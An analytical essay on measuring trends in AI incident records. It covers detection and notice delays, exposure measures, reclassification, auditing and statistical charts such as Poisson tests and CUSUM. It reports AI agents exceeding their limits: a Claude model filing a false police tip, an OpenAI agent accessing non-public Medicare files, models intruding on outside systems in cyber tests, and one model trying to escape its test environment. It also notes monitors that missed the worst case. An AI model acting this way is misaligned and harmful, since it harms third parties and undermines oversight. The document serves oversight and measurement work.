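Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company's explanation that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, stopped the testing process, and told the police on 7 October,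 according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Detection took 72 days and notifying the police took another 9, so almost all of the delay that the police complained of came before Anthropic discovered the tip.

The Australian case has a similar total but a very different division. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the event on 18 June to the company's email on 10 September. That count mixes time zones, because the event took place early on 19 June in Australia. The interval is 83 days when both dates are Australian.

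Documents that the Australian government released in November make it possible to divide those 83 days into detection and notice. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The team may have found it somewhat earlier, so detection took at most 54 days and notice took at least another 29.

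| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice | Time to detect | Time to notify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | 83 days |
| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |

The companies' totals were almost identical, but the breakdown suggests that Anthropic should look first at its monitoring, and OpenAI at what happened between its security team's record of the incident and the email. Albanese said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch".

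A reviewer should count notice as given when the developer sends it, because the developer does not control how quickly the recipient reads it. OpenAI emailed an address where members of the public can report security problems, which the agency's staff checked once a day. They saw the message about 36 hours after it arrived and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. The developer does choose where to send the notice, though, and an inbox for public reports was a poor choice for telling a government that an AI agent had broken into one of its systems.

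These two cases are not a trend. They come from different companies, so they cannot show that either company is changing. Detection was slower in the later case (72 days, against at most 54) but notification was faster (9 days, against at least 29), so someone could claim either decline or improvement by choosing one indicator. Neither developer has published typical delays for comparable incidents. After the German wiki case, OpenAI said that the field had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. In its framework, published on 16 September, OpenAI promises an initial notice "as soon as possible" for cases that affect third parties, which gives a reviewer no number of days to measure against.

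A trend would require a series of measurements from one company. For example, a developer might take a median of 6 days to notify affected parties in one quarter, then 8, 13 and 21 days in the next three, with around a dozen incidents each quarter. If the reviewer found that the same approval step delayed most of the later notices, they would have good reason to call this an adverse trend.

A long time to detect can result from a more thorough search. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes how Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, which it disclosed in late July. That search had missed a batch of transcripts, and when the company widened it, it found a fourth incident, from January. Because this incident had gone undetected for more than six months, finding it raised Anthropic's average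 time to detect. The date of discovery is therefore of limited use unless the record also states which search found the incident and how far back that search went.

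## Telling a rise in risk from a rise in use or detection

The fourth incident in Anthropic's record raised the company's count in August, but it happened in January, so it was not evidence that the models were behaving worse by August. A reviewer needs a way to separate changes in a developer's safety from changes in how much its systems do and how closely it watches them.

### The counting identity

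The number of incidents in a record depends on four quantities:

expected recorded incidents = true rate × exposure × probability of detection × probability of recording

The true rate is the number of incidents per unit of activity, such as a million agent runs. Multiplying it by exposure, the amount of activity, gives the number of incidents that happen. The probability of detection is the share of those incidents that a person or monitoring program notices, and the probability of recording is the share of noticed incidents that someone enters in the record. The product of all four is the average number of recorded incidents, and the actual count will vary around it by chance.

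*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the same influences but treats detection and recording as one. Separating them is useful in a review of a single company, because weak monitoring and staff who are reluctant to record incidents need different remedies.

The table applies the identity to an invented developer. Each row after the first changes the baseline in one or two places.

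| Change | Incidents per million runs | Runs (millions) | Detected | Recorded once detected | Incidents in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 10 | 40% | 75% | 30 |
| Better detection | 10 | 10 | 80% | 75% | 60 |
| More use | 10 | 20 | 40% | 75% | 60 |
| Higher risk | 20 | 10 | 40% | 75% | 60 |
| Higher risk, fewer reports from staff | 20 | 10 | 40% | 37.5% | 30 |

The number of logged incidents doubles when detection rises from 40 to 80 per cent, even though the systems are as risky as before. More use or higher risk can also double it, so a reviewer cannot tell from the count alone which of these has happened. The last row shows the most dangerous case, because risk has doubled and the count has not changed.

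A reviewer can also calculate the change in the true rate by dividing the growth in the log by the growth in exposure, detection and recording. If a log grows sixfold in a year while runs double, detection improves by half and recording stays the same, the true rate has doubled (6 ÷ 2 ÷ 1.5 = 2). But nobody knows exactly how much detection has improved, so the reviewer should also try a high estimate. If detection tripled in this example, the true rate did not change (6 ÷ 2 ÷ 3 = 1).

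Each incident belongs in the period when it happened, even if it was found later. Counting this way makes the most recent period look safer than it was, because some of its incidents have not been found yet. Epidemiologists correct for this by "nowcasting", which means using past delays to estimate how many recent cases have yet to be reported. If a developer has usually logged 60 per cent of a quarter's incidents by the end of the quarter, then 12 incidents in the latest quarter point to a final total of about 20. The correction is unreliable when the delays are changing, for example because the developer has just installed a better monitor.

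### Choosing a measure of exposure

The best measure of exposure depends on the failure. An agent run is one attempt at a task and may last minutes or days. A tool call is a single instruction from the agent to another program, such as a request to open a web page.

| Failure | Suitable measure | How another measure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff set up a test environment wrongly | Separate test set-ups | Many runs of one faulty set-up look like many independent failures |
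| An agent exceeds its task during long work | Agent-hours | Longer runs raise the rate per run even if each hour is as safe as before |
| An agent takes a harmful action on an outside website | Tool calls that reach outside systems | Runs that never touch an outside system dilute the rate |
| A system reveals users' private data | Users whose data it can reach | A few customers' automated jobs add runs without exposing more people |

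The choice of denominator can greatly change an incident rate. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) counts six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006 in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, or about 43 per million. After the fourth incident, Anthropic counted seven such runs, and by then it had searched roughly 481 million transcripts. That is about 15 per billion, nearly 3,000 times lower for almost the same set of events. The larger total includes many records of other kinds of work, so the smaller one is a better measure of exposure for this failure.

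Even the smaller figure has a drawback, because four of the seven runs repeated one test and all four attacked the same company. A reviewer who wanted to know how often people had set up tests wrongly would do better to count test set-ups. The length of the runs matters too. Each of the seven involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, which gave the model far more opportunities than a run of a few minutes.

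An overall incident rate can hide a rise in one kind of work when the mix of work changes. For example, a developer might carry out 1 million cybersecurity tests in a year, with 50 incidents, and 9 million ordinary coding runs, with 9 incidents, for an overall rate of 5.9 per million. The next year it carries out the same number of cybersecurity tests, with 100 incidents, and 99 million coding runs, with 99 incidents. The overall rate falls to about 2 per million, even though the rate in cybersecurity tests has doubled. Reviewers need a separate rate for each kind of work to see this increase.

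Changes in how developers organise agents can have the same effect. If a developer replaces one 20-hour run with 40 half-hour runs by smaller agents and the number of incidents stays the same, the rate per run falls to a fortieth with no gain in safety. A reviewer should therefore choose the main measure before seeing the results and check whether a second measure shows the same trend. Outsiders can rarely do this because data on use do not exist or are not public for most kinds of AI harm (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026). An auditor inside the company can usually get the number of runs and hours from its computing logs.

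### A test on driverless cars

California requires companies that test driverless cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year, with penalties for non-compliance. Researchers therefore have a fairly complete count of incidents and a matching measure of exposure, which they lack almost everywhere else in AI. Abraham and colleagues used these data to find out how much researchers can learn from a less complete record.

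The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mostly on press reports, was the less complete record. It held 565 reports describing 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025. The mean reporting delay was 170 days, and 57 per cent of months had no recorded incidents.

The two records barely agreed. From 2019, the database had 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the state's collision reports ranged from 0 to 22. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reports raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant, so delay was not the main reason for the disagreement.

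The researchers also wanted to know whether a computer could use such data to judge how serious a type of incident had become. They defined six phases:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has observed an incident, which does not prove that none has happened.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents are sporadic, at a very low rate.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls.
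4. Endemic, unmitigated: the rate stays persistently high.
5. Endemic, mitigated: incidents continue at a lower rate and with less severity.
6. Rare, mitigated: controls are working, though some risk remains.

Each phase is meant to suggest a response, from early monitoring to mandatory reporting, audits and sustained enforcement. But when the researchers applied the same classification rules to both records, they got the same phase in only 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. The rules also put driverless cars in "rapid expansion" in February 2025. Abraham and colleagues attribute this to the growth of fleets, although growth in use alone should not qualify under their own definition.

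This is why they prefer expert judgement, informed by statistical models, to an automatic trigger based on a count. They tried the approach by reading the incident reports, excluding Tesla's cars, which a human was supervising. They identified three turning points in California from the remaining reports: the first incident involving Waymo in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an incident in October 2023. Two of these matched important changes in the state's collision data.

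The result is encouraging but of limited use to a trend reviewer. Abraham and colleagues assumed that profit-seeking companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so that changes in the number of incidents came mainly from changes in miles driven. They acknowledge that this reasoning identified changes in deployment rather than in underlying risk. A reviewer cannot assume that an AI developer's systems have not become more dangerous, because that is what the review is meant to find out.

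They attribute the number of incidents to more driving, not worsening safety, but this conclusion also needs care. It rests on the number of incidents in the database staying flat between December 2020 and November 2024 while the rate per million miles declined. The decline had a p-value of 0.274, meaning that a change at least this large would appear more than a quarter of the time if the rate had been constant. The mileage data therefore do not rule out a constant rate or a modest rise.

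Adjusting for exposure can also reveal a rise in risk that doesn't show in the raw count. Abraham and colleagues found that the count for deepfakes (faked images, audio or video) surged in 2023. When they adjusted for media attention and the availability of tools, they found that the risk had increased earlier, in March 2022. They measured availability by the number of "stars" that users had given eight software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. People can star a tool without using it, so the March 2022 date is less certain than it looks.

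Automatic rules are still useful because a fixed rule prevents a reviewer who likes the company from explaining away every increase. An expert can then judge what a signal means, provided they write down their assumptions and say what evidence would change their answer.

### When a constant bias cancels out

Incomplete records may still show the direction of change. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than absolute numbers when the bias in reporting is stable. If a developer always detects 40 per cent of its incidents and records three-quarters of those, its log contains 30 per cent of the total every year. The reviewer does not need to know that percentage, because it cancels out when comparing one year's count with another's as a ratio. In that case, if the log grows from 30 incidents to 45, total incidents have grown by half.

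The arithmetic is correct, but the argument holds only if the "stable" condition is met. The framework's own case study, on chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm or fail to discourage it, shows how easily that condition can fail. An automated search of the AI Incident Database found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The case study's estimate of the number of harmful conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, at least a 5,000-fold increase.

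Most of that increase appears to come from a change in what people reported. Both entries for 2024 were individual suicides. The entries for 2025 were six individual cases, three safety tests and three composite accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A company that publishes an estimate for its whole user base can add thousands of cases in a day. Reading these numbers as a trend would therefore be badly misleading. Mengesha and colleagues use them only as a lower bound on harm and estimate exposure separately.

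Their framework does have a safeguard. It sorts each type of harm by whether exposure and harm per unit of exposure are rising or falling:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per unit of exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per unit of exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If the uncertainty is too large to tell how the risk has changed, the analyst labels the harm "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that the change should be at least as large as the uncertainty around it. By that standard, a doubling of the incidents in a developer's log is little evidence that risk has risen if detection may have improved fivefold.

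### Unstable detection in 2026

Detection at Anthropic changed abruptly in July. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. Anthropic says neither it nor its evaluation partner had known that the test machines were connected to the internet. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Before 23 July, the probability of detecting this type of incident seems to have been close to zero.

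Anthropic says its first search missed the January incident because the company wanted to disclose incidents quickly and left an AI agent to look for relevant transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and Anthropic then extended the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

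Of the four incidents of this kind in the record, one occurred in January 2026 and three between April and July. Sorting them by date of discovery makes them look like a sudden deterioration, because three were discovered in July, one in August and none earlier in the year. Four incidents are too few to show a trend even when sorted by date of occurrence, and Anthropic has not published how many comparable tests it ran in each period.

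A thorough search for one kind of incident may not improve detection of another. Anthropic published the results of the large scan in early September but did not discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police until 28 September. The company considers that incident less severe, so the scan's conclusion may still be right. But the scan seemed thorough, and a reviewer who assumed it was thorough for every type of failure would have been too confident.

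The probability of detection can also vary within one type of incident. Anthropic tried its new monitoring tools on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The tools that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. Monitors that check an agent's reasoning afterwards would have caught two of the incidents but missed the one Anthropic considers most worrying, which involved the Mythos 5 model. So a developer might detect most incidents and still miss the worst, and a single average probability of detection would hide this.

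OpenAI also changed how it records incidents. On 16 September, its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a new process for tracking, investigating and disclosing such behaviour, and reported on six cases from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. If the process works, OpenAI's log should grow faster after September even if its models behave no worse. A reviewer should mark the date on any chart of the company's incidents and not compare the months before and after it without correcting for the change.

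### Tens of thousands of incidents

Mills (2026) reported a much larger number in *Scoop* on 26 September, writing that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The number came from unnamed sources, who expected it to grow. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) repeated it the next day with new calls for government action, but this second story does not make the number more certain. The 75 driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database generated more than seven reports each, so a reviewer who counted reports instead of incidents would mostly have measured press attention.

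The total also combines very different events. According to Mills, it includes internal tests and real use, successful and failed attempts to bypass safeguards, and some exercises in which the companies deliberately tried to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the events are not known to have caused real-world harm, so many would not be incidents in the sense used here, though some would be near misses. The total is not comparable with the 80 or more loss-of-control incidents that OpenAI reportedly disclosed to California's investigators, which must follow a much narrower definition.

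Mills adds that the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a small percentage of bad behaviour can produce a very large count. Ten thousand incidents in 500,000 runs is 2 per cent, which is high for ordinary work. The same number would be about 0.002 per cent of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched. A reader who doesn't know which total applies cannot tell whether the report describes a common failure or a very rare one.

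A rate from one kind of test also cannot show how often a model would behave the same way in normal use. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to leave its closed test environment in 1.5 per cent of the runs in one experiment, but the company had designed those tasks so that the model could solve them only by leaving. The percentage is still useful for comparing Opus 5.5 with another model on the same tasks.

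The report is important evidence that the developers' published accounts cover only a small part of what their monitoring finds. It cannot show an adverse trend, because nobody has published an earlier count made the same way.

### Changed classification rules

Even when detection and recording are perfect, a count can change because the rules for what it includes have changed. Nuclear regulation had a clear example in 2026. When NRC inspectors find that a plant operator has failed to meet a requirement, and could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause, they call this a performance deficiency. It becomes a finding only if they decide it is more than minor. The NRC then rates the finding green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing significance.

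On 18 May the NRC introduced new questions and numerical thresholds for this decision. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes several, including one for safety equipment that had a deficiency but could still do its job. The deficiency is now minor if the equipment needed no repair, revised procedure or new analysis to remain usable. Otherwise it is a green finding. The NRC says it aims to make such decisions more objective and to concentrate on the issues that matter most for safety.

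These may be good reasons, but the number of green findings could fall after May without any plant becoming safer. An analyst who compared 2025 with 2027 could mistake the effect of the new thresholds for an improvement across the industry. To avoid this, the analyst can apply the 2026 thresholds to a sample of deficiencies from 2025 before making the comparison. Another option is to concentrate on white, yellow and red findings, since the changes do not address how inspectors classify anything above green.

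AI developers also reclassify events, sometimes within weeks. In July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (the match between a model's conduct and its developer's intentions). In September, after more analysis, it concluded that the models' behaviour did reflect two forms of misalignment. The revision was reasonable and Anthropic explained it openly, but a log sorted by type would show a fall in operational failures and a rise in misalignment even though no new event had occurred in either category.

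A developer can prevent this confusion by keeping the original classification next to the revised one, with the date and the version of the rules, so that a reviewer can recount the whole series under either version.

### Low counts and the fear of reporting

A developer that logs fewer incidents may be the more dangerous one if it detects incidents poorly or its staff don't report them. Suppose two developers have equal exposure and their staff record everything they notice. The first logs 10 incidents and detects 10 per cent of those that occur, so it had about 100. The second logs 60 but detects 80 per cent, so it had about 75. A regulator that ranked them by their logs would send its inspectors to the second developer, even though the first had more incidents.

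The law can even reward poor detection, because a developer that never looks for incidents has none to report and saves the cost of searching. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that Anthropic's search shows how expensive it is to know about incidents. A regulator could reduce this advantage by requiring each developer to state how much of its activity it searched, with what method, and for which kinds of failure. Readers could then tell whether a report of zero incidents came from a search of 1 per cent of runs or all of them.

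Punishing people for mistakes they report also reduces recording. An engineer who leaves a test machine connected to the internet, and notices before the test begins, may be the only person who knows about it. If the last colleague to report such a mistake lost a promotion, the engineer has good reason to disconnect the machine and say nothing. Incidents that harm outsiders are harder to hide because the victims may complain, so near misses tend to disappear from the log before serious incidents do. If the number of near misses falls sharply while serious incidents continue as before, a reviewer should suspect that people have stopped reporting.

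Anthropic says it follows a "blameless postmortem culture", in which investigators look for things to fix rather than someone to punish. Outsiders cannot easily confirm that staff experience it this way. An auditor could interview staff privately, and check how many near misses each team reports and whether the people who reported them suffered for it.

Companies face the same choice as their employees when they report to a regulator. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues draw on reporting systems in health care and transport to conclude that such systems work only if reporting is in the interest of those who must do it. They warn that broad or vague duties can discourage participation or overwhelm the regulator with poor data. They recommend starting with mandatory reports only for narrowly defined, severe events, and voluntary reports for lesser harms.

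That advice conflicts with GovAI's proposal to make near-miss reports mandatory. Voluntary reports have a serious drawback for trend review because a company can stop filing them whenever it becomes nervous, perhaps after a lawsuit, and its record will then appear to improve. Mandatory reporting should make the chance of a near miss being recorded more stable, although Gailmard and her colleagues are right that it may produce grudging, uninformative entries.

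A safe harbour of the kind GovAI proposes might make a mandatory reporting duty easier to accept. It should protect prompt and complete reports, but not a company that conceals an incident or keeps repeating it. It could also leave the regulator free to act on evidence from other sources, so that a company could not escape responsibility for a serious breach just by reporting it first. This arrangement would probably increase the number of reported incidents at first. If regulators or journalists treated that increase as proof that safety had worsened, they would punish companies for the openness the safe harbour was meant to encourage. The first year under the new rules is better used as a new baseline.

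However, a safe harbour does little to improve detection, because it benefits companies that report what they have found but gives them no reason to search harder.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor with access to the developer's logs can estimate what share of incidents were detected and recorded. The most direct method is to run the new detector on old records. Suppose a developer logged 18 incidents in the first quarter, installed a better monitor, and logged 36 in the third. If the auditor runs the new monitor on the first quarter's transcripts and finds 34 incidents, the comparison becomes 34 with 36, and most of the apparent rise disappears. This works only if the developer has kept the old transcripts in full, including those nobody flagged at the time.

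The auditor can also plant test events, which are invented incident records placed among the real logs without the monitoring team's knowledge. If the team finds 40 of 50, it detects about 80 per cent of incidents like these, though with so few planted events the true figure could plausibly be from about 67 to 89 per cent. Repeating this every quarter would show whether detection was improving. The planted records should resemble subtle failures as well as obvious ones, and they must never cause a real action outside the company. The auditor has to remove them before anyone counts the incidents.

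Anthropic did something similar when it tried its new monitors on old incidents. That test is a limited measure of detection because it used only incidents that people had already found, and undiscovered ones may well be harder to detect.

An auditor can look for missed incidents by sampling unflagged logs. In Anthropic's large scan, about 472 million transcripts passed the first stage without a flag. If an auditor read 3,000 of them at random and found nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, which would mean up to 472,000 missed incidents. To be reasonably sure that the scan had missed no more than ten, the auditor would have to read more than 140 million and find nothing. Random samples are therefore good for estimating how often minor events go unnoticed, but nearly useless for ruling out rare, serious ones. To find those, the auditor should concentrate on the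 riskiest work, such as tests of cyberattack skills with reduced safeguards.

Recording needs a separate check. The auditor can sample alerts that staff confirmed as genuine and look for each one in the incident record. If 45 of 60 appear there, staff recorded three-quarters of the confirmed alerts in the sample.

Finally, the auditor can compare the log with outside discoveries. If a developer's log has 60 incidents of a certain type, and outsiders independently found 20, 15 of which are also in the log, then the log probably holds about three-quarters of all such incidents, which suggests a total of about 80. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The method works only if outsiders are as likely to find an incident the developer missed as one it caught. In practice, developers and outsiders both tend to notice conspicuous incidents,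 which makes the estimate too low.

Suitable outside lists are beginning to appear. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. The UK's AI Security Institute said it had documented 19 actions by models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's September account of four incidents did not cover the one the institute had reported, so an auditor should check whether the company's internal record includes it.

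## Testing for a trend when incidents are few

A rise in incidents may be due to chance, even after a reviewer has corrected the count for exposure and, as far as possible, for detection. Monthly counts vary even when a developer's practice stays the same, and when there are only a few incidents a month, a bad month can look alarming. Statisticians have worked on this problem for decades in factories, hospitals and physics laboratories. Their methods apply fairly well to AI incidents, provided the reviewer is careful about what counts as one incident.

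### The Poisson model

The usual model for rare events is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count. If a developer averages λ incidents a month, the probability of exactly k incidents in a month is

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. A developer that averages 2 incidents a month will have none in about 14 per cent of months, 1 in 27 per cent, 2 in 27 per cent, and 3 or more in 32 per cent. So in about a third of months it will have at least half as many again as its average, even though nothing about its practice has changed.

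The Poisson model assumes that the underlying rate is constant, that incidents happen one at a time, and that one incident does not make another more likely. It also implies that the variance of the counts, a measure of how widely they scatter, equals their mean. *Multichart Schemes for Detecting Changes in Disease Incidence* uses this property in monitoring disease, and a reviewer can use it as a rough check on the model. Abraham and colleagues compared the mean and variance of their monthly counts of driverless-car incidents, which were 0.62 and 0.75, and concluded that the model fitted well.

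### Comparing two periods

Suppose a developer had 4 incidents in one half-year and 14 in the next, with the same number of agent runs in each. If the true rate did not change, each of the 18 incidents was equally likely to fall in either half, as with 18 tosses of a fair coin. The probability that 14 or more would fall in the second half is 4,048 ÷ 262,144, or about 0.015. This is the p-value, and it is one-sided because it counts only increases. It is below the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the result is a signal.

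If the second half had 2.5 times as many agent runs as the first, it contains 2.5 ÷ 3.5 of the exposure, so each incident had a 71 per cent chance of falling there without any change in the rate. The p-value for the same counts rises to about 0.38, and the increase in incidents is no longer a signal that the rate rose.

Statisticians call this the conditional test because it takes the total of 18 as given. *Bayesian index of superiority and the p-value of the conditional test* (2016) relates it to a Bayesian method and cites an early use of it, checking clover seed for a weed called dodder. The calculation is exact. According to *The uniformly most powerful test of statistical significance for counting-type experiments*, the usual bell-curve approximations become unreliable when there are few events, which is also when an exact test is easiest to carry out.

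A p-value of 0.38 does not show that the developer's practice stayed the same. In this example the rate per run rose by a factor of 1.4, but the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) runs from about 0.4 to 5.8, so the rate might have halved or increased fivefold. Even with equal exposure, where the result is significant, the interval runs from about 1.1 to 15. Reporting the interval with the p-value shows how uncertain an estimate based on 18 incidents is.

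### Control limits

A reviewer who receives new figures every month needs a standing rule rather than a single test. One such rule is to examine every month in which incidents reach a control limit, a count that a stable developer would rarely reach. With a baseline of 2 incidents a month, 6 or more occur by chance in about 1.7 per cent of months, so a limit of 6 produces a false alarm about once in 60 months on average. This average wait is 1 divided by the monthly probability of a false alarm, as *Dynamic Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Time Between Events* (2025) explains for charts whose successive results are independent.

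The rule averages five years between false alarms, but it is slow to detect real change. If the developer's rate doubles to 4 a month, the count reaches 6 in only about 21 per cent of months. The average wait for a signal is nearly five months, and there is a 23 per cent chance of no signal in the first six. A lower limit would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms. With a limit of 5, the average wait for a doubled rate falls to under three months, and a stable developer sets off an alarm about once in 19 months.

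The limit must also change with exposure. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* describes one hospital that set off an alarm after its patient numbers rose substantially, which meant its control limit was probably too low. An AI developer that doubles its agent runs should expect 4 incidents a month instead of 2, and a reviewer who keeps the old limit of 6 will get a false alarm about every five months.

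### Many categories at once

Reviewers usually sort incidents into categories, and each category adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a reviewer watches 20 independent categories, each with a baseline of 2 incidents a month and an alarm at 6 or more. If the developer's practice does not change, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 28 per cent each month and 98 per cent over a year. The reviewer will investigate about four false alarms a year on average.

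One remedy is to raise the limit to 8, which cuts the monthly chance of any false alarm across the 20 categories to about 2 per cent. But a category whose rate has doubled then reaches the limit in only 5 per cent of months. The average wait for a signal is therefore almost 20 months, during which an AI developer may replace its models several times.

Another remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of signals that are false. Abraham and colleagues did this when they compared driverless-car incidents in the six months before and after each of 17 events, such as fatal crashes and new regulations. None of the 17 comparisons was significant after the correction. This method is less strict than raising the limit for every category, and it suits a reviewer who can follow up some false leads as long as most leads are genuine.

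A reviewer can also keep the lower limit and limit the initial response to a quick check. Four false alarms a year are tolerable if each takes an afternoon of reading incident entries, but not if each leads to a formal inspection. The reviewer should not search all 20 categories, find the one that rose, and report its p-value as if it were the only category tested.

### Adding up small excesses

A monthly limit takes no account of earlier months. Counts of 4, 3, 5 and 4 in successive months never reach a limit of 6, but they total 16, twice the 8 expected from a developer with a baseline of 2 a month. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects this kind of rise by carrying small excesses forward from month to month. The statistician Page first described the method in 1954, according to *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, which applies it to the health of newborn babies.

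Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the version for rare events:

C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + Y(t) − k)

Here Y(t) is the number of incidents in month t, and C(t) is the running total, which starts at zero. Each month the reviewer subtracts the reference value, k, from the total. The total never falls below zero, so a long run of months with few incidents cannot hide a later rise. The chart signals when C(t) exceeds a control limit, h.

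The best reference value depends on the baseline rate, λ₀, and the higher rate that the reviewer wants to detect, λ₁:

k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁ / λ₀)

The value of k for detecting a doubling from 2 to 4 is 2 ÷ ln 2, or about 2.9. In the table, k is rounded to 3, and the control limit is also 3.

| Month | Incidents | Calculation | CUSUM | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 3, raised to zero | 0 | No |
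| 2 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 3, raised to zero | 0 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 3 | 0 | No |
| 4 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 3 | 1 | No |
| 5 | 3 | 1 + 3 − 3 | 1 | No |
| 6 | 5 | 1 + 5 − 3 | 3 | No |
| 7 | 4 | 3 + 4 − 3 | 4 | Yes |

The CUSUM signals in month 7, although no month reached the simple limit of 6. The total was last at zero in month 3, which suggests that the rise began around month 4. A reviewer should therefore look for the cause from about month 4 onwards, not only in month 7.

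With these settings, the CUSUM gives a false alarm about once every 85 months on average, compared with once every 60 months for the simple limit. It takes about 4.2 months on average to detect a doubled rate, compared with 4.7. The CUSUM is better on both counts, but the gain is modest because two incidents a month provide little information, whichever chart is used.

### Baselines that are too short

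All these calculations treat the baseline of 2 incidents a month as known. The reviewer has to estimate it from past incidents, and the estimate may be poor. A developer with 24 incidents in 12 months averages 2 a month, but its true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.8. At that rate, the limit of 6 produces a false alarm about once every 15 months instead of once every 60.

Heidema and colleagues simulated the use of a CUSUM when its user ignores this uncertainty. In every scenario with an estimated baseline, there was a 40 to 60 per cent chance that false alarms would come more often than the user intended. Earlier researchers had recommended a baseline of at least 200 periods, or nearly 17 years of monthly figures. Even that may be too short when incidents are very rare, because at an average of one incident every ten periods, the frequency of false alarms still varied widely after 1,000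 baseline periods.

A baseline without any incidents is worse still, because the estimated rate is zero and the first incident sets off an alarm however long the developer had gone without one. Heidema and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the control limit as if the true rate were at the top of its plausible range. For a developer with no incidents in 12 months, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is about 0.25 incidents a month, or one every four months.

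Researchers tested the method on reports of chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, among travellers returning from 86 countries. They used 2014 to 2016 as the baseline and monitored each country from 2017 to 2023. The uncorrected chart gave 26 alarms, of which 14 matched documented outbreaks and 12 were classed as false. The corrected chart gave 10 alarms, of which 9 were classed as genuine. The researchers judged the alarms by searching for published reports, so an alarm classed as false could have been an outbreak that nobody wrote about.

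The correction removed 11 false alarms, but the corrected chart found five fewer outbreaks. That trade-off may suit a disease network, since a false alarm can lead to travel warnings and damage a country's economy. False alarms do much less harm when a reviewer of an AI developer responds to a signal by asking for more records, so that reviewer might reasonably prefer the chart that finds more real problems.

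### Time between very rare failures

Monthly counts are of little use for the most serious failures. If a developer has one serious incident every 200 days on average, 86 per cent of its months will have none. Fang, Khoo and Lee (2013), in *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring*, note that ordinary control charts can then have meaningless limits and frequent false alarms. The alternative is to measure the gap between one incident and the next. If incidents follow the Poisson model and the average gap is θ, then

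probability of a gap of t or less = 1 − e^(−t/θ)

If the average gap between incidents is 200 days, two incidents would fall within 10 days of each other by chance about 5 per cent of the time. A reviewer could treat any gap this short as a signal, but a single gap is a weak guide because short gaps are common in random data. Fang and colleagues describe a chart that adds up several successive gaps. In this example, four gaps should total about 800 days, and there is a 5 per cent chance that they total less than 273 days.

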